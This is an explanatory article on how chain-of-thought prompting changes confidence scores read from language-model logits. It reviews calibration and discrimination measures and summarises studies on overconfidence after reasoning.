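# Chain-of-thought prompting and the confidence scores read from a language model's logits

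## What is a confidence score read from a model's logits, and when is it informative?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Before writing each piece, it computes a probability for every candidate in its vocabulary, and whoever runs the model can often read these probabilities with almost no extra computation. Researchers and engineers therefore often treat the probability a model assigns to its own answer as a confidence score, which should be high for right answers and low for wrong ones. A medical service could use the score to refer doubtful answers to a doctor. A firm could save money by having a small model answer most questions and sending only the low-scoring ones to a large model.

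Chain-of-thought prompting makes the model write out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. This usually raises accuracy on problems that take several steps. The model also computes the answer's probability from text that now includes those steps, so the score changes along with the answer. Whether the score improves depends on how it will be used. Some users want to read it as the probability that the answer is right, while others only need right answers to score higher than wrong ones. A score can meet either need without meeting the other.

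### From logits to a score

Models read and write tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words, single letters or punctuation marks. At each step the network produces one raw number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so that a token $i$ with logit $z_i$ gets the probability

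$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the only candidates are the letters A, B, C and D, with logits of 5, 3, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are roughly 148, 20, 7 and 3, so A gets a probability of 0.83, B gets 0.11, and C and D share the rest. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding ten to all four would leave the probabilities unchanged. Softmax also maps large differences to probabilities that are close together near 1. With two candidates, a logit difference of 4.6 gives the higher one a probability of 0.99. Increasing that difference by half, to 6.9, raises the probability only to 0.999.

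Scores are easiest to read on multiple-choice questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave the model a question with lettered options, ended the prompt with the word "Answer" and looked at the probabilities of the letters. This layout helps because each option corresponds to a single token and the model sees all the options before it chooses. If the model doesn't see the options, the probability of an answer is split among its paraphrases. For example, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, and neither string's probability is the probability of that answer. If the model reasons first, the letter comes at the end of a long passage and a program has to find it. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, solved this by telling the models to end with a short tag containing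 only the letter of the solution.

A free-form answer usually runs to several tokens. The basic score is then the product of their probabilities, each computed given the question and the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

where $x$ is everything the model has read and $y$ is the answer, $L$ tokens long. The literature's name for this is maximum sequence probability. It shrinks with length whatever the quality of the answer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and fifty give about 0.005. The usual repair is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them up, which gives the geometric mean, 0.9 in both cases. Papers often report its reciprocal, perplexity, for which lower is better. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, a study of models that take images as well as text, compute all such scores over the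 tokens of the final answer and leave the reasoning out. Had they included it, the product would mostly have measured how predictable several hundred words of prose were.

The third method makes a second call to the model. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question together with an answer it had already produced, asked whether the proposed answer was true or false, and took the probability of "True" as the score. Their name for it is P(True); "verification score" is the plainer term. Welch and colleagues ask for "yes" or "no" and rescale so that the two add up to one:

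$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

This avoids the problems of paraphrase and length because the judgement is always one word, but it requires another call to the model. The verification score also differs from the answer's own probability, since it measures how likely the model is to endorse a string it has been given rather than how likely it was to write that string.

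### Three prompts, and what "zero-shot" means

Most comparisons in this literature use some or all of three types of prompt. A direct zero-shot prompt contains the question and an instruction to give only the answer. A few-shot prompt without reasoning adds a few solved examples before the question, each consisting of a question and its answer. A chain-of-thought prompt leads the model to write out its steps before answering, either through an instruction or through examples that include the steps.

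"Zero-shot" strictly means "without examples", whether or not the model reasons before answering, although papers sometimes use it as shorthand for answering directly. In zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt tells the model to think step by step but gives no examples. Welch and colleagues use this method on most of their datasets and add four examples on one. Fu and colleagues include one example, a problem about a car's average speed, in both of their prompts. Their direct prompt gives only the letter of the solution, and their chain-of-thought prompt adds the arithmetic. Their "direct" condition is therefore not zero-shot, which is an advantage because the example problem stays the same while the reasoning varies.

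If an experiment compares a zero-shot direct prompt with a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt, it adds examples and reasoning at the same time, so a change in the scores could come from either. Zellinger and Thomson (2024), in *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*, also ran a few-shot prompt without reasoning, which isolates the effect of the examples. Their experiment also differs from the other two in when the model reasons. Fu and colleagues and Welch and colleagues let the model reason while answering, which can change the answer as well as its score. Zellinger and Thomson put the reasoning in the verification call, after the model has answered, so it can change only the score.

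### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if, among all the answers that receive 0.8, 80% are right, and likewise at every other value. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice material for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 tended to be right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time. A user who trusted GPT-3.5's score would have expected about one error in 25 answers and found more than ten.

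Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses this into one figure. One sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average score}_b\bigr|$$

A calibration error of zero is perfect, but the measured error can depend on how the answers are binned. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each of ten bins. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, instead used ten bins of equal width, so all scores above 0.9 fall into one bin. If most scores are close to 1, that bin may hold nearly all the data.

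Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving or squaring every score leaves it unchanged. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones.

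The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better and a constant score of 0.5 gives 0.25. It is a proper loss, which Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, define as a loss whose expected value is minimised by reporting the true probability. Overstating confidence therefore never lowers the expected loss. A version for multiple-choice questions adds up the squared errors over all the options and can reach 2, so Brier scores from different papers may be on different scales.

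For many practical purposes the natural picture is a curve. In selective prediction the system answers only when the score clears a threshold and abstains otherwise. Raising the threshold increases the abstention rate, and if the score is any good the error rate among the remaining answers falls. Plotting error against abstention (or against coverage, the share of questions answered) shows what each refusal buys. The prediction rejection ratio, PRR, summarises that curve by placing it between two others, one for rejecting answers at random and one for an ideal ranking that rejects every wrong answer first:

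$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area between the score's curve and the random curve}}{\text{area between the ideal curve and the random curve}}$$

A random ranking scores 0 and an ideal ranking scores 1; a negative value again means the ranking is backwards. Some papers use only the first part of the curve. *ReDAct* (2026), for instance, counts only rejection rates up to 50%, on the grounds that heavy rejection artificially inflates quality. These scores are not directly comparable with scores for the whole curve.

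Welch and colleagues prefer PRR because it largely removes the advantage a model gets from being more accurate. A chain-of-thought prompt often changes accuracy, and a model that makes fewer mistakes has a lower error curve even if its scores rank answers no better than before. Welch and colleagues also report the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which still rewards accuracy. It averages over all thresholds the probability that the system accepts an answer *and* the answer is wrong. AUGRC is relevant to deploying a system, but PRR and AUROC are more suitable for testing whether the score itself got better or worse. Welch and colleagues regard ECE as less informative for abstention, since a threshold needs only a good ordering. That is right if the threshold can be tuned on labelled data, but an operator who wants to set it in advance, at "answer only if the chance of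 being right is at least 95%", needs calibrated scores.

### Ten answers, seven right

A small example shows how much these measures can differ. A model answers ten questions and gets seven right. The table gives three sets of scores it might have assigned to those answers, with ECE computed over ten equal-width bins.

| Scores | Average score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
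| 0.7 for all ten answers | 0.700 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.999 for the right answers, 0.99 for the wrong ones | 0.996 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.999 for all ten answers | 0.999 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0 |

The constant 0.7 is perfectly calibrated and useless for choosing among answers. Any threshold accepts all ten or none. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out this degenerate case, a zero ECE with an AUROC at chance, as a reason to report both measures. (Calibration also needs enough answers per bin to mean much. Put each of the ten answers in a bin of its own and the ECE of the constant score jumps from 0 to 0.42.)

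The second set overstates accuracy by about 0.30, and a user who believed the scores would expect almost no errors. Yet every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. Rejecting answers that score below 0.995 removes only the three wrong ones, so abstaining on 30% of the questions reduces the error rate from 30% to zero. Rejecting only one wrong answer would leave two errors in nine, or 22%, and rejecting two would leave one in eight. The Brier score is still worse for this set than for the constant 0.7, because it includes a large penalty for each of the three near-certain wrong answers and no extra credit for an ordering that appears only in the third decimal place.

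The third set has the same ECE as the second to two decimal places and nearly the same Brier score, and the two sets look the same on a chart of scores from 0 to 1. But the third set's scores don't rank correct answers above incorrect ones, so no threshold helps separate them. When scores cluster near 1, neither the average score nor the ECE shows whether they contain a usable ranking.

### Where the scores have carried information

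People use these scores partly because early results were encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed lettered answer options, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, including some that were hard for them. Calibration improved with model size and with a few examples in the prompt. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it similarly described the pretrained model on its *GPT-4* page as "highly calibrated", but added that its later training reduced this calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found the same effect in a model tuned on preference comparisons.

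In the original study, accuracy and calibration both dropped markedly when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. Comparing concrete alternatives seems to be easier for a model than judging whether any of them is true. The option-letter score measures the first ability, so it isn't a general measure of what the model knows.

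These scores also tend to be less informative for longer outputs. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) grouped the outputs of two pretrained models by length. The plain product of token probabilities reached a PRR of 0.71 on outputs of one or two characters but only 0.26 on those above 210. The PRR for perplexity fell just as far, so correcting for the number of tokens does not solve the problem. The groups also differ in task (the short outputs include multiple-choice letters, while translation and summarisation supply longer ones), so length may not be the only cause. Still, these scores work better on answers of a few tokens, which is the usual length of a final answer after a reasoning chain.

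Verification scores have given less consistent results. Kadavath and colleagues found that without examples the scores were poorly calibrated and typically near 0.5, and that adding examples mainly improved calibration, with less effect on AUROC. Vashurin and colleagues found them mostly no better than random in their two models, of 7 and 12 billion parameters, and suggested that the models were too small. Size cannot be the full explanation, because Srey and colleagues found that verification scores from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.48 on science questions and 0.82 on questions about obscure people and things.

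The same experiments include a real example of what the ten-answer table shows. On trivia questions, the sequence probabilities of Ministral-3-8B had an ECE of 0.29 and an AUROC of 0.83. The same model's verification scores were far better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.05, but ranked answers far worse, with an AUROC of 0.63. Choosing between them on calibration alone would have meant picking the weaker ranking. When Srey and colleagues fitted a function from the raw sequence probabilities to the observed rate of right answers, the ECE fell to 0.13 and the AUROC did not change. With some labelled answers, this sort of bad calibration is easier to fix than a poor ranking.

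How deep it goes has a mathematical expression. Write $C$ for whether an answer is right, $S$ for its score and $p$ for the share of right answers. Srey and colleagues prove that

$$\left|\,\text{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(C,S)}{2p(1-p)}}$$

where $I(C,S)$ is the mutual information between the two, a measure of how much knowing the score reduces uncertainty about correctness. If 70% of answers are right and the score carries 0.01 nats of information (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms), AUROC must lie between about 0.35 and 0.65. A constant score carries none and is stuck at 0.5. They prove as well that the entropy of a model's token distributions, a close relative of the answer's probability that measures how widely each prediction is spread, can carry as little information about correctness as one likes. Their construction takes a right and a wrong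 response that part ways at one decisive word and continue equally fluently after it. This establishes that the failure is possible and leaves open how often it happens.

Measurements suggest that how informative a confidence score is depends heavily on the questions. For Qwen-3-4B, Srey and colleagues report sequence-probability AUROCs of 0.74 on trivia and 0.70 on science, but 0.33 on questions about obscure people and things, where wrong answers tended to score *higher* than right ones. Those scores still contain information, since reversing the ranking would give 0.67, but the scores alone don't show that the ranking is backwards. Hobelsberger and colleagues, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, found an AUROC of 0.67 on yes/no questions and about 0.84 on three other tasks, one of them grade-school arithmetic. The gap between 0.67 and 0.84 is not small, but small differences deserve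 little weight because the samples contain at most 500 questions.

Softmax gives every token some probability, so a confidence score of exactly 1 can only come from rounding, but such scores are common. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o mini returned a raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of queries from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the larger GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. A logarithm can spread out scores such as 0.99 and 0.999, but it cannot separate answers that all score 1.0. An operator who wants GPT-4o mini to abstain on some of that 45.7% therefore needs another signal.

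## How do the scores change when the model reasons before answering?

In 2024 Zellinger and Thomson warned that reasoning can worsen a model's confidence scores even while it improves accuracy. They were building a system that gives easy questions to small models, passes harder ones to larger models and declines the rest, so they needed a score that could separate good answers from bad. They tested the effect of reasoning on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite false answers. The model answered each question, and a second call, for verification, produced the confidence score, here the probability of "Y" as opposed to "N".

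They compared three prompts for the second call. With a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt, the scores clustered tightly at the two extremes and were a poor signal for abstention. With a zero-shot prompt, they formed a smooth distribution with a single peak, and at high abstention rates the error among the remaining answers fell to 0%. A few-shot prompt without reasoning gave results between these two. Its scores also had a single peak, but the distribution was less symmetrical, and they were worse than the zero-shot scores for identifying incorrect answers. Both the examples and the reasoning therefore seem to have made the scores less useful.

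### More accurate verdicts, less useful scores

When Zellinger and Thomson used the scores to predict whether each answer was right, the chain-of-thought prompt nevertheless gave the most accurate predictions. They were correct 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the prompt with examples alone and 73% for the zero-shot prompt.

These results are compatible because accuracy measures only how many scores fall on the correct side of a single cut-off, not how far they are from it. Abstention depends on the whole range of scores. A cautious operator needs to identify the safest "yes" answers, and can't do so if the verifier gives them all the same score.

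Suppose half of a model's answers are right. One verifier scores each answer either 0 or 1, and it classifies 79% of the right answers and 79% of the wrong ones correctly, so its AUROC is 0.79. If the system accepts every answer that scores 1, 21% of the accepted answers are wrong, and no stricter threshold is available to lower that share. A second verifier's scores form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong, and its AUROC is about 0.81. At its best cut-off, midway between the two peaks, it classifies only 73% of each group correctly, so 27% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the system accepts only the top-scoring tenth of answers, however, about 8% of them are wrong.

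Real scores are rarely exactly tied, and clustered scores can still rank answers well. But the chain-of-thought scores performed poorly even after a transform that spreads out close values.

### The log transform

For a verification score $p$, Zellinger and Thomson print the transform as

$$t(p) = \begin{cases} \log\dfrac{1}{1-p} & \text{if } p \ge 0.5 \\[2ex] \log 2 - \log\dfrac{1}{p} & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

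with natural logarithms. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9, so each tenfold step towards certainty adds the same amount. At the other end, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 become −1.6, −3.9 and −6.2. For multiple-choice questions they apply the upper branch to the probability of the chosen option.

The transform is meant to help with calibration. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve that converts scores into estimated chances of being right, and it works poorly when most scores lie between 0.98 and 1. With 50 labelled MMLU questions, the transform reduced the ECE of the smallest Llama 3 model from 0.111 to 0.066. In the pair's follow-up, *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, it reduced ECE by 28% on average across six benchmarks, all with zero-shot prompts. The transform can't improve a ranking, since it leaves the scores in the same order.

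The printed formula seems to contain a mistake. Zellinger and Thomson describe the function as symmetric around 0.5, but it maps 0.99 to 4.6 and 0.01 to −3.9. The value also jumps from 0 to 0.69 as the score passes 0.5. Subtracting log 2 in the upper branch as well would fix both problems and give 3.9 and −3.9. The follow-up prints a third version, with $\log(1/(1-p))$ above 0.5 and $\log(1/p)$ below it. This version gives 0.99 and 0.01 the same value, so it can't distinguish a confident "yes" from a confident "no". That seems to conflict with the original aim of mapping "N" verdicts to negative numbers and "Y" verdicts to positive ones, so it is probably a misprint too. Anyone reusing the transform should add the missing terms. The jump in the 2024 version doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't explain the poor result with chain-of-thought.

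### How far the TruthfulQA result reaches

The experiment covers one dataset, and Zellinger and Thomson don't name the model. They show the loss of discrimination as curves, without an AUROC or PRR to compare with other work. Even if all 817 questions counted towards the three accuracies, each would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the gap between 74% and 73% could easily be noise. The five-point lead of chain-of-thought is less likely to be.

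Those accuracies should also be compared with the accuracy of always predicting "right". In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, nine models answered between 36% and 72% of TruthfulQA questions correctly. For a model at the top of that range, always predicting "right" would be correct 72% of the time, almost as often as the zero-shot verifier's 73%. The abstention curve is therefore better evidence than the verifier's accuracy that the zero-shot scores carried information.

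Some models give extreme scores even without reasoning in the verification call, so a zero-shot prompt doesn't guarantee a smooth distribution. In the follow-up, GPT-4o mini returned complete certainty on 26.7% of TruthfulQA questions with a zero-shot prompt, compared with 0.2% for GPT-4o and none for the five Llama models. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the figure for GPT-4o mini was 76.2%.

### Seven models on MMLU

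In that experiment the model reasoned about an answer it had already given. Reasoning more often comes before the answer, and Fu and colleagues tested this case on more than 15,000 MMLU questions. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. Each model answered every question twice, once directly and once after writing at least three reasoning steps. The score was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose.

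Accuracy rose with reasoning, and so did the average score of every model. The table gives the calibration results, with the direct prompt before each arrow and the chain-of-thought prompt after it. The "same answer" columns cover only the questions where a model chose the same option under both prompts.

| Model | ECE, all questions | ECE, same answer | Brier, all questions | Brier, same answer |
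|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.21 | 0.51 → 0.60 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 → 0.29 | 0.06 → 0.21 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.29 | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.56 → 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.39 → 0.41 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.62 | 0.41 → 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.12 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.37 | 0.27 → 0.28 |
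| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.09 | 0.28 → 0.22 | 0.17 → 0.17 |

Over all questions, ECE rose for five models and fell for the two from OpenAI. The same-answer columns help explain the two decreases. They cover the questions on which a model gives the same answer under both prompts, so its accuracy is the same and any change in ECE must come from the scores. On these questions, ECE rose for all seven models, by a large amount for the two Llama models but by only 0.02 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemma. These questions are probably easier than average, but that doesn't bias the comparison, because the same questions are used for both prompts.

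The ratio of Brier score to ECE in the table shows how extreme the confidence scores became under the chain-of-thought prompt. If a model always gave its chosen option a probability of exactly 1, its ECE would equal its error rate. Its Brier score, summed over the options, would be twice its error rate, because each mistake adds 1 for the chosen option and 1 for the correct option, so the ratio would be exactly 2. Under the chain-of-thought prompt, the ratio is between 2.0 and 2.1 for every model. Under the direct prompt, it is 4.6 for the two Llama models and between 2.2 and 2.6 for the rest. Fu and colleagues don't specify that they sum over the options, but a Brier score of 0.80 for Mistral would make little sense otherwise.

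After reasoning, the scores of all seven models were not far from a constant 1, so the ECE was roughly equal to the error rate. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini already had scores close to 1 when they answered directly. Reasoning could add little to their confidence but still corrected some of their answers, so their ECE fell. This drop reflects better accuracy and does not help an operator tell which answers are wrong.

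Fu and colleagues' results show that a chain-of-thought score is a poor estimate of the chance that the answer is right. But they report neither AUROC nor PRR, so their results don't show how much the ranking suffered or whether the score became useless for abstention, as the TruthfulQA scores largely did.

### Does reasoning favour wrong answers?

Fu and colleagues also found that the average score rose more for wrong answers than for right ones, a finding they put in their paper's title. Much of the difference could be a ceiling effect, because right answers already score close to 1 under the direct prompt and have little room to rise. The finding therefore does not necessarily mean that reasoning specifically strengthens mistakes.

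If a right answer has a probability of 0.95 and a wrong one has 0.75, and reasoning widens the gap between the chosen option and its rivals by 3 units on the logit scale in both cases, the probabilities rise to 0.997 and 0.984. The wrong answer gains 0.23 and the right one only 0.05, although the logit shift is the same. The right answer still scores higher, but the change does practical harm because a threshold of 0.9 would have rejected the wrong answer before reasoning and accepts it afterwards.

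The comparison also involves two different sets of mistakes, because reasoning corrects some wrong answers and introduces others. If the mistakes it corrects are mostly low-scoring, the average score of the remaining mistakes rises even if no individual score changes. One could test both explanations by taking the questions on which the two prompts give the same answer, splitting them into right and wrong answers, and measuring the change in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which has no ceiling. The averages in the paper can't show whether either explanation is correct. Fu and colleagues ran their significance tests on log probabilities, but log probabilities can't exceed zero, so they have the same ceiling.

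A higher confidence score after reasoning does not show that the reasoning helped. Confidence rose in nearly all 57 subjects for nearly every model. The largest increases were mostly in science, where working through steps tends to help. In history and moral disputes, reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy and often lowered it, but confidence in wrong answers still rose markedly.

Fu and colleagues picked out two questions by hand as examples. One asks which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model's reasoning listed all four as symptoms, including bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, and then gave bradycardia as the answer. This was correct, and the model gave it a probability about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly, even though its reasoning had argued against it. The other question asks whether two short scenarios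 describe something clearly wrong. The model reasoned coherently to the wrong option and gave it 94%, compared with more than 99% in typical cases of sound reasoning. If that difference were common, the scores could still be used to rank answers near the top of the scale, but two chosen examples can't show how common it is.

These results come from one benchmark and one pair of prompts, and mostly from small models. Fu and colleagues say the effect of model size and performance on open-ended tasks still need to be tested.

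### Earlier studies gave mixed results

The idea that reasoning harms calibration predates both experiments. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's first LLaMA models at 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. In-context learning means giving a model solved examples in its prompt instead of retraining it. On four reasoning benchmarks, the examples included written explanations, so the model explained its reasoning before answering. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times with different examples and read the confidence score from the answer token.

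With the largest model, going from no examples to four raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 36% to 64%, and raised ECE from 0.05 to 0.28. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, accuracy rose from 39% to 65% and ECE from 0.04 to 0.21. On StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions need several facts at once, accuracy rose from 45% to 67%, but ECE fell from 0.20 to 0.16.

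Zhang and colleagues concluded that calibration degrades significantly once a model writes out a long explanation. But their main results can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the examples, because they didn't test few-shot prompts without reasoning on the same benchmarks. Examples alone can have a large effect. On SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, adding a single example to a prompt without explanations raised the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 61% to 93% and doubled its ECE from 0.08 to 0.16. On AG News, where the task is to sort news stories by topic, a single example reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.04.

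Their closer analysis of a sample of 100 reasoning questions found that larger models and longer prompts produced more wrong answers with high scores. One CommonsenseQA item asks what you would do if you were curious but blind and paralysed, and the expected answer is "analyse". All three models wrote an explanation and then chose a different answer. The smallest gave its wrong answer a probability of 0.50, the middle one 0.87 and the largest 0.97.

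A year later, *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made a cleaner comparison, with a chain-of-thought prompt that added only an instruction to think step by step. It tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 229 questions from StrategyQA and 100 from WebQuestions, a set of factual questions with short answers. Accuracy rose from 60.3% to 67.2%. Expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over two kinds of score, fell from 30.3 to 29.6 percentage points, which is too small a difference to count as a change on 329 questions.

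They also used a measure that treats right and wrong answers separately. Macro-average calibration error, or MacroCE, takes the average shortfall from 1 among right answers and the average score among wrong answers, then combines the two with equal weight:

$$\text{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - \bar{s}_{\text{right}}) + \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}\right]$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score in each group. Rearranged, this is half of one minus the gap between the two averages. Raising every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged, and it improves only when right answers pull away from wrong ones. Despite its name, MacroCE is closer to a measure of discrimination than to one of calibration.

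By this measure, the step-by-step prompt made the scores worse, raising MacroCE from 54.6 to 62.3. Nearly all of the increase was in the scores based on the answer's own probability, averaged over its tokens, where MacroCE rose from 67.8 to 82.6. For verification scores, it rose only from 41.5 to 42.0. Wordier answers may explain some of the increase, since Zhao and colleagues note that the answer's probability becomes an unstable score when the answer includes words such as "Jamaican people speak" around the part that matters. The sizes of these figures are also uncertain, because the paper includes a MacroCE of 106.3 for another type of score, which is impossible for the average it defines. The two errors may have been added without halving the sum, which would not affect the direction of the change.

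The verification result contrasts with what Zellinger and Thomson found, possibly because the model reasoned at a different point. Zhao and colleagues let the model reason before it answered, then asked for a verdict straight away. In the TruthfulQA experiment, the model reasoned before giving its verdict. The two studies also used different questions, so this explanation is a guess.

What the model writes before answering also matters. In the method that gives the paper its title, the model first lists relevant facts and their sources, then reflects on them, and then answers. This reduced ECE to 22.8 and MacroCE to 47.0, both better than with the standard prompt, with an accuracy of 64.0%. When Zhao and colleagues left out the reflection, MacroCE rose to 70.5, worse than with ordinary chain-of-thought. They link the improvement to answers that express reservations, such as a remark that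 the evidence is insufficient. These appeared in 8.8% of cases, compared with 3.9% under chain-of-thought, and tended to have lower scores and lower accuracy. The full method also reduced ECE on StrategyQA for three open models of 13 billion parameters, in one case from 19.4 to 11.1. Text written before an answer therefore doesn't always inflate the score, though the model remained overconfident even with this method.

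### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly report similar results, but few isolate the effect of reasoning on logit-based scores. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) is useful here because it compares two prompts that both contain examples, only one of which adds reasoning. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on TruthfulQA, AUROC fell from 0.794 to 0.569 when the prompt included reasoning. This large drop appears to confirm the 2024 result.

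This evidence is weaker than it looks. The same results give an error rate, averaged over all levels of coverage, of 0.001 without reasoning and 0.006 with it, so almost every answer must have counted as right. Each AUROC therefore depends on a handful of wrong answers and could vary widely by chance. On TriviaQA, where errors were common, AUROC hardly changed, from 0.532 to 0.539, so the scores were close to useless for ranking answers with or without reasoning. ECE rose from 0.046 to 0.087. The results list confidence stated in words separately, which suggests but doesn't prove that the other scores come from token probabilities.

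Several papers report overconfidence in models trained to reason at length before answering. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) finds that these models are generally overconfident, and more so with deeper reasoning, especially on tasks where the extra reasoning doesn't improve accuracy. The history and moral-dispute questions in MMLU fit this pattern. Adding a chain-of-thought prompt made no difference on average to these models' calibration or accuracy, as one would expect if they reason whatever the prompt. The direct prompt that earlier experiments used as a baseline may therefore no longer prevent reasoning. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) also links larger reasoning budgets to overconfidence, but it argues for measuring calibration from the probabilities a model states in words, because deployed systems don't expose token likelihoods. Stated confidence can change differently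 from logits, so this result is only indirect evidence about logit-based scores.

As another indirect sign of confidence, Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, recorded whether models kept their first answers when told to think again. On causal judgement questions that the models had first answered directly, GPT-4-turbo kept 39% of its answers and Mistral Large 2 kept only 13%. Both became much less likely to change their answers when a structured prompt had first led them to plan their reasoning. GPT-4o kept 83% after answering directly, and the structured prompt made little difference. Persistence and token probability were only partly related in their data, so this result can't replace a measurement of the logits.

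*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured token probabilities at every step of the chain, not only at the answer, and found that average confidence stayed nearly constant instead of climbing. Calibration error still grew from step to step because accuracy varied. After the usual conversions, the scores were above 0.8 for both right and wrong final answers, and their rank correlation with correctness was only 0.17. These probabilities measure how predictable the model's wording is at each step, so they can stay level throughout a chain while the probability of the final answer letter jumps at the end. The study also used the correctness of the final answer to evaluate every step, which is a rough standard for the early ones.

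The most direct evidence on recent large models comes from a choice of method in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), which uses logit-based scores from Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model in its thinking mode. The paper observes that final-answer probabilities can be "heavily saturated" in reasoning models, especially after a long chain. On two benchmarks, the researchers therefore cut the chain at 95% of its length, asked for a one-token answer and used the option probabilities at that point instead of the final answer's probability. For models that don't reason first, they read the score at the answer token as usual. They give no figure for how often saturation occurs.

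## Why does written reasoning push the answer's probability towards 1?

A reasoning chain usually contains the answer before the model gives it. Once a model has written "3 + 5 = 8, so they have 8 apples", the next number it gives will almost certainly be 8, even if adding 3 and 5 was wrong. The answer's probability then mostly measures how well the answer fits the chain. It leaves out the chance that the model, run again on the same question, would write a different chain and reach a different answer.

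### One chain and all possible chains

Let $x$ be the question together with a chain-of-thought prompt, $r$ a reasoning chain and $y$ an answer. The overall probability that the model ends up with $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

where $p(r \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes chain $r$, and $p(y \mid x, r)$ is the probability that it then answers $y$. The sum is an average over every chain the model could write, weighted by how likely each one is. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, take this average as the definition of a model's confidence in its answer. Nobody can compute it exactly, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows $10^{800}$ different chains of 200 tokens. A single run yields only $p(y \mid x, r)$ for the one chain the model happened to write. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and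 Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, make the same point: one completion doesn't reveal how much support an answer would get from the other chains.

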